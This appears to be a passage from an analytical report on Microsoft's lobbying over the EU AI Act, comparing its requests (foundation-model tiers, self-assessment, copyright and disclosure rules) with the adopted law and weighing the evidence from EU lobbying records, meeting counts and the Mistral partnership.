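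If a supplier of CV-screening software decided its product was harmless, the authority would receive a notice under Parliament's text. Under Microsoft's proposal, the authority would have to learn of the product some other way before it could ask about it. Microsoft was probably right that authorities would struggle to review every notice, but even unread notices would have given them a list of products to inspect. More than a hundred civil-society organisations objected to the exception altogether because it let a company decide whether the law applied to it. Parliament's legal service thought a compromise version gave providers too much discretion. According to a note from the Council of the European Union, negotiators nevertheless agreed on the classification mechanism on 24 October.

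### The updated position of 13 October

In a paper dated 13 October, Microsoft told member states that its "updated position" was that the Act should address foundation models by "focusing only on the most capable category of models on the market and anticipated". Corporate Europe Observatory took this to mean that developers of all less powerful foundation models would have no obligations. Firms that used those models for high-risk purposes would still have had obligations.

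The Council was discussing a related idea. In a note of 17 October, its Spanish presidency proposed what became known as the tiered approach, as the Council of the EU document sets out:

- Developers of all foundation models would document and evaluate them, and give information to firms building on them.
- Developers of "very capable" models would also have to assess and reduce risks, and accept regular red-teaming by approved outside testers and checks by independent auditors. The computing power used in training would at first decide which models these were.
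- Providers of general-purpose systems used "at scale" would have to manage risks and accept outside red-teaming too. The provisional threshold was 10,000 business users or 45 million end users.

Microsoft's position would have dropped the duties for ordinary models but allowed for duties on "very capable" ones. It would not have exempted Microsoft. The Future Society, a think tank, estimated that about ten providers would have models in the "very capable" category, including Microsoft, OpenAI and Google.

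The tiered approach became public on 17 October, four days after the date on Microsoft's paper. Corporate Europe Observatory concluded that Microsoft clearly had "insider knowledge" of the talks. But Smith had publicly asked the EU for a similar limit in June, so Microsoft could have written the October sentence without a leak.

It seems quite likely that somebody told Microsoft what the presidency was planning. The presidency had consulted member states on its ideas between 4 and 12 October, so officials in many governments knew of them by the time Microsoft finished its paper. The word "updated" also suggests that something had prompted a revision. But the quoted sentence does not show that Microsoft had been told, because it contains no detail specific to the presidency's plan, such as the thresholds for users.

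Google responded differently. Corporate Europe Observatory reported that Google wanted negotiators to reject the tier for advanced foundation models. But in the paper that compares model tests to car crash tests, Google recommended rejecting the tier for general-purpose systems "at scale". It argued that popularity is a poor guide to risk, since millions of people might use one model for trivial tasks while a few officials use another for critical decisions.

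Google preferred no tiers but would accept one for models with new capabilities. It wanted to identify these models by testing their performance and to leave the details to voluntary codes. It rejected computing power as a measure, although Microsoft had accepted it as a starting point in its May plan. Google's paper differs from the campaign group's account of it, which is a reason to read the Microsoft quotations with some care too.

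### The November deadlock and the December deal

France, Germany and Italy opposed binding rules more firmly than Microsoft did. Microsoft's October position would have kept some rules in the Act for the most capable models, including those of its partner OpenAI. Verfassungsblog's *BigTech's Efforts to Derail the AI Act* (2023) reports that the talks stalled on 10 November, when the three governments refused to accept tighter regulation of foundation models. Parliament's negotiators walked out. The three governments then circulated a paper calling for codes of conduct with no sanctions at first, according to Euractiv's *France, Germany, Italy push for 'mandatory self-regulation' for foundation models* (2023). France and Germany hoped to build up their own AI developers, such as Mistral AI in Paris, and feared that the rules would hold these companies back.

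Stanford CRFM recorded that developers in the trade association DIGITALEUROPE had also argued against a two-tier regime, while the European Digital SME Alliance wanted requirements for foundation models. Brando Benifei, one of Parliament's two lead negotiators, said on 15 November that leaving the matter to later implementing acts might end the deadlock but was "not the desired scenario", according to Mangin in *Interinstitutional negotiations on AI, France, Germany and Italy unite to oppose rules*.

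On 28 November the presidency of the Council of the EU offered a lighter compromise. It dropped the outside red-teaming from developers' duties and let them use codes of practice to show that they complied. It would also presume that a model belonged in the top tier if its training took more than 10²⁶ floating-point operations, or basic arithmetic steps.

The negotiators reached a political agreement on 8 December. They kept two tiers and called the models in the upper one "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk", meaning a risk of large-scale harm from the most advanced capabilities. The final threshold was 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the November figure, so the upper tier covered more models than the presidency had proposed. Developers can argue that a model above the threshold does not belong in the upper tier, and the Commission can add models below it. Developers of free, open-source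 models are exempt from some documentation duties unless the model has systemic risk. The Commission enforces the rules on models through its new AI Office.

### The requests and the adopted law

| Microsoft's request | Adopted Act, with changes made in 2026 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Rules only for the most capable models | Article 53 sets duties for general-purpose models at every level of capability. Articles 51 and 55 define the systemic-risk tier and add duties for it. | Mostly refused |
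| No references to independent experts | Article 55 requires developers of systemic-risk models to evaluate and attack-test them, but not to use outsiders. Article 92 lets the Commission appoint independent experts. | Mostly granted |
| Exemption for models not placed on the market | Article 2 excludes research, testing and development before release. Under Recital 97, a model inside its developer's own commercial product normally counts as on the market. | Mostly granted |
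| AI disclosure only for image, audio and video | Article 50 covers chatbots, unless it is obvious that they are AI, and requires machine-readable marks in AI-generated text. The 2026 amendment gave systems already on the market until 2 December 2026 to add the marks. | Refused |
| No copyright disclosure | Article 53 requires a copyright policy and a public summary of the training content. | Refused |
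| Energy efficiency in place of environmental impact | Annex XI asks for a model's known or estimated energy consumption, in documents that authorities can request. | Mostly granted |
| Self-assessment of high-risk status, shown on request | Article 6 allows this, but Article 49 requires the provider to register the system. The 2026 amendment changed the registration duty. | Mostly granted |

The Act's copyright rule is in one way broader than the one Microsoft opposed. Parliament had asked for a summary of copyrighted material, whereas the Act requires a summary of all training content. This removes the most practical objection to Parliament's version, which was that developers would have to work out who owns each text.

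The law limits self-assessment in ways that Microsoft's request, as quoted, did not mention. A provider can use the exception only if its system poses no significant risk, for example because it does a narrow or preparatory task. A system that profiles people is always high-risk. Software that ranks job applicants by their CVs would normally fall under this rule, so its provider could not use the exception.

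Parliament and the Council amended the Act in July 2026 through a regulation called the Digital Omnibus on AI. The Commission had proposed it in November 2025, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026). The Commission wanted to abolish registration for providers that consider their Annex III systems not to be high-risk, which would have left almost exactly the arrangement Microsoft requested in 2023. Digital Policy Alert's *Council of the European Union adopted Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation* reports that lawmakers kept a registration duty but changed it. They also postponed the duties for Annex III systems from August 2026 to December 2027.

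The rules on AI-generated text have begun to affect companies. In August, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109* (Uuk, 2026) reported that the AI developer Anthropic had explained how it would mark text from its Claude models.

### Microsoft's response to the finished law

Microsoft has publicly presented the Act as consistent with its existing practice. It wrote that it had "long embraced responsible AI", was aligning its policies with the law and had updated contracts to prevent improper use of its systems. Microsoft's *Innovating in line with the European Union’s AI Act* describes groups of lawyers, engineers and policy staff checking the company's products before the Act's first bans took effect in February 2025. Microsoft says it also added those bans to an internal policy on restricted uses.

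In July 2025 the Commission published a voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models, which thirteen independent experts had drafted to help developers show that they meet the Act's requirements. Reuters' *Microsoft likely to sign EU AI code of practice, Meta rebuffs guidelines* (2025) reported that Smith said Microsoft would probably sign, while Meta refused. MLex's *Microsoft commits to EU's code of practice for AI models* (2025) reported that Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic, Mistral and Google had signed by 31 July. The Act's duties for new models took effect on 2 August, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them in August 2026.

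The code restores some of the outside testing that Microsoft had wanted to leave out of the Act. Signatories commit to having independent evaluators test their systemic-risk models, unless a model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the signatory cannot find qualified evaluators.

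## What do lobbying records show about Microsoft's access and influence?

The adopted Act includes, at least in part, several things Microsoft asked for. It is much harder to tell whether Microsoft's lobbying is the reason. EU records show fairly well who met whom but rarely what they said, and they show almost nothing for the Council.

### What the EU makes public

Organisations that lobby the EU enter their budget, staff, memberships and hired consultancies in the EU Transparency Register. LobbyControl, a German campaign group that often works with Corporate Europe Observatory, describes the register as "riddled with inaccurate data" in *The EU’s 2026 Corporate Lobby League* (2026). It blames a shortage of staff to check entries and the lack of legally binding rules with real sanctions. The group suspects some large lobbies of declaring too little, and found at least 16 organisations whose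 declared budgets looked implausibly high.

The Commission discloses the meetings that commissioners, their personal staff (known as cabinets) and directors-general hold with lobbyists. Until 2025 it did not routinely disclose meetings with more junior officials, including many of those who work on a law day to day.

Parliament's records were less complete. According to Schyns, only the rapporteurs, who lead Parliament's work on a law, and the shadow rapporteurs, who follow it for the other political groups, had to declare their meetings on the AI Act. Other members did not have to, and neither did any assistants. One assistant said that successful lobbyists prefer to meet assistants because assistants "do the drafting".

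Freedom-of-information requests can uncover minutes and emails from the Commission, but they do not cover the meetings of members of Parliament. The Council has the sparsest records of the three institutions. Its diplomats do not have to declare meetings with lobbyists, and many member states keep no register of their own. An EU official told Schyns that this was entirely a matter for each government. National freedom-of-information requests can still uncover papers sent to governments, as they did with Microsoft's in Sweden.

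### Microsoft's declared spending

Microsoft's financial year runs from July to June, so its declared budgets do not match calendar years. BusinessLIVE's *Study shows Facebook, Google and Microsoft are top spenders on lobbying* (2021) and The Next Web's *Tech companies spend €113M per year on lobbying EU policies* (2023) report figures that campaigners took from the register in those years. The 2023 figures come from LobbyFacts and LobbyControl.

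| Register data | Declared annual spending on EU lobbying |
|---|---|
| As of June 2021 (usually given as the figure for 2020) | €5.25 million |
| As of September 2023 | €5 million |
| July 2023 to June 2024 | €7 million to €7.99 million |
| As of May 2026 | €7 million |

The two studies were snapshots, so they do not show what happened in the time between them. Companies can also declare a range, and researchers may pick different points within it. This may be why LobbyControl calculates a rise of 40 per cent since 2020, which implies a starting figure of €5 million.

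Microsoft's lobbying budget was roughly flat between the first two dates. The technology sector's total rose from €97 million to €113 million over the same period, according to Corporate Europe Observatory's *Big Tech lobby power in Brussels continues to grow* (2023). Elsewhere the group linked that increase to the debate on general-purpose AI and the largest companies' growing budgets, but Microsoft's figures do not fit this explanation. Microsoft's budget rose the following year, which included most of the trilogue. By 2026, Meta (at least €10 million), Amazon (€9 million) and Apple (€8 million) all declared more than Microsoft.

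These sums cover more than lobbying on the AI Act. Microsoft's register entry lists more than twenty subjects, including AI, taxation, energy and competition. Microsoft says it takes "a broad view" of what to count, including blog posts, conferences, sponsorships, replies to consultations and fees to trade associations. A company that counted only meetings would declare less for the same activity.

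For the year to June 2024, Microsoft declared 15 lobbyists, equivalent to 6.7 full-time posts. Most spent half their time on EU matters. Microsoft did not count executives and experts who only occasionally attend meetings. It also paid five outside firms a total of between €1.3 million and €1.8 million. One was Covington & Burling, whose lawyers write the Inside Privacy blog.

The register entry also lists dozens of other organisations that Microsoft belonged to, sponsored or worked with, including BSA, Allied for Startups, DIGITALEUROPE and the Centre for European Policy Studies (CEPS). CEPS, a think tank, led the study supporting the Commission's impact assessment for the Act. Schyns counts it among the channels through which technology companies reach policymakers, and notes that Andrea Renda, who worked there, also held a university chair funded by Google. Renda saw no conflict of interest.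 Such funding can bring attention and goodwill, but it did not produce agreement in this case. Engler and Renda's 2022 study recommended duties for model developers that Microsoft was then resisting.

### Meetings with senior Commission officials

LobbyFacts lists 221 meetings between Microsoft and senior Commission officials from December 2014 to early 2025, though some appear twice. Nine entries, excluding an event for Czech women in AI, have AI or language models as a listed subject and fall between the White Paper and the political agreement of December 2023.

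| Date | Microsoft met | Subject as published |
|---|---|---|
| 16 June 2020 | Cabinet of Věra Jourová (values and transparency) | Disinformation, AI |
| 25 September 2020 | Director-general for justice | Data protection, scams, AI and AI liability |
| 28 September 2020 | Cabinet of Margrethe Vestager (digital policy) | Follow-up to the White Paper |
| 28 May 2021 | Cabinet of Thierry Breton (internal market) | Cloud, platforms and AI regulation |
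| 2 March 2023 | Vestager's cabinet | AI Act |
| 28 April 2023 | Vestager and cabinet | Large language models and search |
| 24 May 2023 | Cabinet of Didier Reynders (justice) | Data protection and AI |
| 29 June 2023 | Commissioner Johannes Hahn (budget) | Technology, including AI and cloud |
| 2 August 2023 | Reynders's cabinet, with other lobbyists | AI |

Microsoft had access to the officials in charge of the AI Act. Three of the meetings were with the cabinet of Vestager, who presented the proposal together with Breton. But the list is incomplete even for senior officials. The Commission published the subject of Microsoft's meeting with Roberto Viola on 9 July 2021 as "Ongoing digital files", and only the minutes, released later, show that they discussed the AI Act. Entries from 2022 such as "Digital policies" may also refer to conversations about the Act. No entry from that year mentions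 AI, although Microsoft was then arguing against the Council's section on general-purpose AI.

The list also includes no meetings on AI between 2 August 2023 and the December deal. Microsoft was still lobbying in October, but it was writing to governments, and the Commission's records do not cover those letters.

For an article published in November 2023, Corporate Europe Observatory counted 97 such meetings on AI that year, with lobbyists of any kind. Of these, 84 (87 per cent) were with companies and trade associations, twelve with civil society and one with academics or research institutes. Google had ten. The article lists large technology companies in the top five places but does not give a total for Microsoft. A later report by the same group puts the corporate share for 2023 at 78 per cent without explaining the difference, possibly because it covers the whole year or uses other categories.

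### Meetings with members of Parliament

Corporate Europe Observatory also counted meetings on AI that members of Parliament had declared. Both counts used data that the monitoring project Parltrack had collected from Parliament's published records.

| | February 2023 count | November 2023 count |
|---|---|---|
| Data collected | 16 January 2023 | 12 October 2023 |
| Declared meetings searched | 35,287 | 12,924, all from 2023 |
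| Counted as a meeting on AI if | its title or related file mentioned AI, or the entry mentioned Parliament's special committee on AI (AIDA) | its title or related file mentioned AI |
| Meetings on AI | 1,012 | 277 |
| With companies and trade associations | 56% | 67% (185 meetings) |
| With civil society | 13% | about 10% |

In the first count, Google had 28 meetings, the European consumer organisation BEUC had 18, Microsoft had 14, Siemens had 12 and European Digital Rights had 11. The count covered several years and 551 lobbying organisations, and Microsoft's meetings were 1.4 per cent of the total, which is a lot for one company. Civil-society representatives told Schyns that they found Parliament more receptive than the Council.

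Of the 277 meetings in the second count, 225 took place before Parliament voted in June. The busiest month was March, when the lead negotiators were proposing duties for general-purpose AI. Members declared 67 meetings that month, including four each with Microsoft, Google and OpenAI and seven with the American Chamber of Commerce, which represents US companies in Brussels.

The November article also reports that Google, Microsoft and the Chamber had "by far the most meetings" with members, as in previous years. This conflicts with the February ranking, in which BEUC came second, Microsoft was barely ahead of Siemens, and the Chamber was not in the top ten. Leaving out the special committee may have changed the older figures, but the article gives no revised ranking, so the February table is the better evidence for the years before 2023.

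Voluntary reporting affects both counts. Some members who had to declare meetings did so only after Corporate Europe Observatory contacted them, and nobody in the far-right Identity and Democracy group had declared a single meeting on AI by early 2023. If members who favour transparency also meet more campaigners, the counts understate industry's share. Keyword searches also miss meetings about the Act that have vague titles and include unrelated ones, such as a meeting about AI in hospitals.

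The counts are also a poor measure of established relationships. The assistant quoted by Schyns said that Microsoft had a team and an office about a hundred metres from Parliament, and that its regular meetings meant it already had a connection when a law like the AI Act came along. Microsoft did not comment for Schyns's report.

### Mistral and the "Trojan horses" report

Microsoft could also have benefited from other companies' lobbying, whether or not it arranged it. In its "Trojan horses" report, Corporate Europe Observatory (2024) argued that two start-ups, France's Mistral AI and Germany's Aleph Alpha, "tipped the scales" against strict rules for general-purpose AI.

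Mistral, founded in spring 2023, had 22 employees but exceptional contacts. Its main lobbyist, Cédric O, had been France's secretary of state for digital affairs until 2022. In office, he had called for more regulation, even if that meant different rules in Europe and the United States. In 2023 he helped start an open letter in which 150 European companies warned that the Act would endanger Europe's competitiveness. France's transparency authority had barred him from lobbying former government colleagues and from owning shares in technology companies. His shares in Mistral were nevertheless reportedly worth €23 million.

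Mistral's representatives met Viola just over two months after the company's creation. They also dined with President Macron at the Élysée, along with another start-up, Dust. Dust's founder, Stanislas Polu, wrote afterwards that for the first time he had said something one week and seen the head of state announce a policy based on it the next. This is unusually direct testimony of influence, although it concerns Macron's announcement and not a provision of the Act.

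In February 2024, after the political agreement but before Parliament's final vote, Mistral and Microsoft announced a partnership in which Microsoft invested €15 million and Mistral would train and distribute its models on Microsoft's servers. The journalist Luca Bertuzzi asked whether the companies had been preparing the deal during the negotiations. He reported that many people involved had noticed Microsoft, Google and other large companies lobbying less towards the end, as Mistral had done the "dirty work" for them. Green members of Parliament asked Breton and Vestager to examine whether Mistral had acted as a front for Microsoft, in breach of the rules on lobbying transparency. The Commission said it would look into the partnership under competition law, which is separate from those rules.

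The report's evidence for the suspicion that Microsoft and Mistral coordinated is the timing and the impression that the American companies had gone quiet. It includes no reply from Mistral, Microsoft or the French government. Even if the two companies were negotiating in the autumn of 2023, that would show only that they had business in common while the Act was under discussion. The report presents no messages between them about the Act, shared draft or payment tied to lobbying that would be evidence of coordination.

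Several facts point the other way. The French government, which Mistral had helped persuade, would accept less regulation of models than Microsoft's October position allowed for. Mistral was also building models, so it had its own reason to fight rules on them. Aleph Alpha, which the report does not link to Microsoft, lobbied the German government for the same result. It met ministers and state secretaries 12 times between June and November 2023 and argued that the law should regulate only applications.

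If Microsoft had been directing Mistral's campaign, it would probably have wanted the Act to set a different computing threshold. According to the report itself, OpenAI's GPT-4 was the only model above the threshold in early 2024. The compromise therefore placed the heaviest duties on OpenAI, Microsoft's main partner, and spared Mistral, whose chief executive, Arthur Mensch, called the Act "perfectly manageable". Microsoft may still have gained, since the duties on OpenAI could have been heavier without the French and German resistance.

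### What would count as evidence of influence?

A law that matches a company's request does not prove influence, because lawmakers may have already wanted the same thing or heard it from somebody else. The case would be stronger if Microsoft asked for a change before anyone else, the text then moved towards its wording, and the drafters explained why. Corporate Europe Observatory has published Microsoft's 2023 papers in full, and reports that the large technology companies proposed exact wording for changes to the Act's articles. A researcher could compare those proposals with each draft of the Act. The group's article quotes the requests and describes the general direction of the talks, but does not make that comparison.

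*Lobbying in the European Union's AI Act* (Padeiro, 2024), a master's dissertation at a Lisbon university, examines what effect Apple, Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft had on the Act. It draws on interviews with seven national representatives, each from a different member state, who had worked on the Act in the Council. All seven regarded lobbying as a normal part of the process and said position papers were central to it. Some found these papers useful on technical points that officials did not understand well, while others complained that there were too many and that they caused confusion.

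One official said in an interview that the Council's 2022 decision to postpone rules on general-purpose AI was a direct consequence of intense lobbying by technology companies. Two others agreed that the companies had swayed the discussion but said they did not get everything they wanted. These accounts are better evidence than a count of meetings because the officials dealt with the lobbyists and followed the negotiations. However, the accounts cover five companies together, not Microsoft alone, and the officials were speaking anonymously about events some eighteen months earlier. They also disagreed about whether lobbying or the complexity of the subject had delayed the Act.

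Padeiro draws a stronger conclusion than the interviews support. Padeiro writes that the dissertation "assumes the existence and influence of lobbying" and aims to demonstrate its impact. It therefore does not test whether the Act would have turned out differently without the companies. For example, Padeiro credits Amazon and Microsoft with pressing for a risk-based approach that the Act "ultimately embraced", but the Commission had already proposed such an approach in its 2020 White Paper, before the Council began to negotiate. When the interviewees discuss particular companies, they mostly talk about Google, which one of them found "aggressive".

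Four interviewees told Padeiro that companies first approached many governments and then concentrated on those whose interests matched their own. This makes it hard to infer companies' influence from whom they met. In Parliament, the centre-right European People's Party and the liberal Renew group held 61 per cent of the declared meetings with companies in the February count, but only 23 per cent of those with civil society. Members of both groups also proposed lighter duties for the original developers of general-purpose AI than the Greens and the Left did. Companies may have persuaded them, or may have gone to members who already agreed. Meetings with allies can still matter, because a sympathetic member may need arguments and draft amendments, but they change fewer minds than one might infer from the number of meetings.

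Research on the 2025 plan to amend the Act faces the same difficulty. LobbyControl reports that companies made up 114 of the 138 participants in five Commission workshops before the plan, compared with nine civil-society organisations. It also cites its joint analysis with Corporate Europe Observatory, which found close similarities between the plan and the demands of large technology companies. The workshop figures are good evidence of unequal access, but they do not show what Microsoft said there or whether the Commission would have proposed less without it.

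French and German industrial policy explains at least as much about the final negotiations of 2023 as Microsoft's lobbying does. The German economy ministry had its own political reasons to take up AI. In April 2023, amid heavy media coverage of ChatGPT, an internal memo recommended making the ministry more visible on the subject. In October the economy minister, Robert Habeck, met French and Italian officials and industry representatives, and afterwards called for "innovation-friendly regulation" that included general-purpose AI. The US government also lobbied European policymakers, suggesting in August 2023 that experts checking foundation models need be only "sufficiently" independent. Microsoft wanted the references to independent experts removed, so even on one of its more specific requests, a much more powerful lobbyist was pushing in the same direction.
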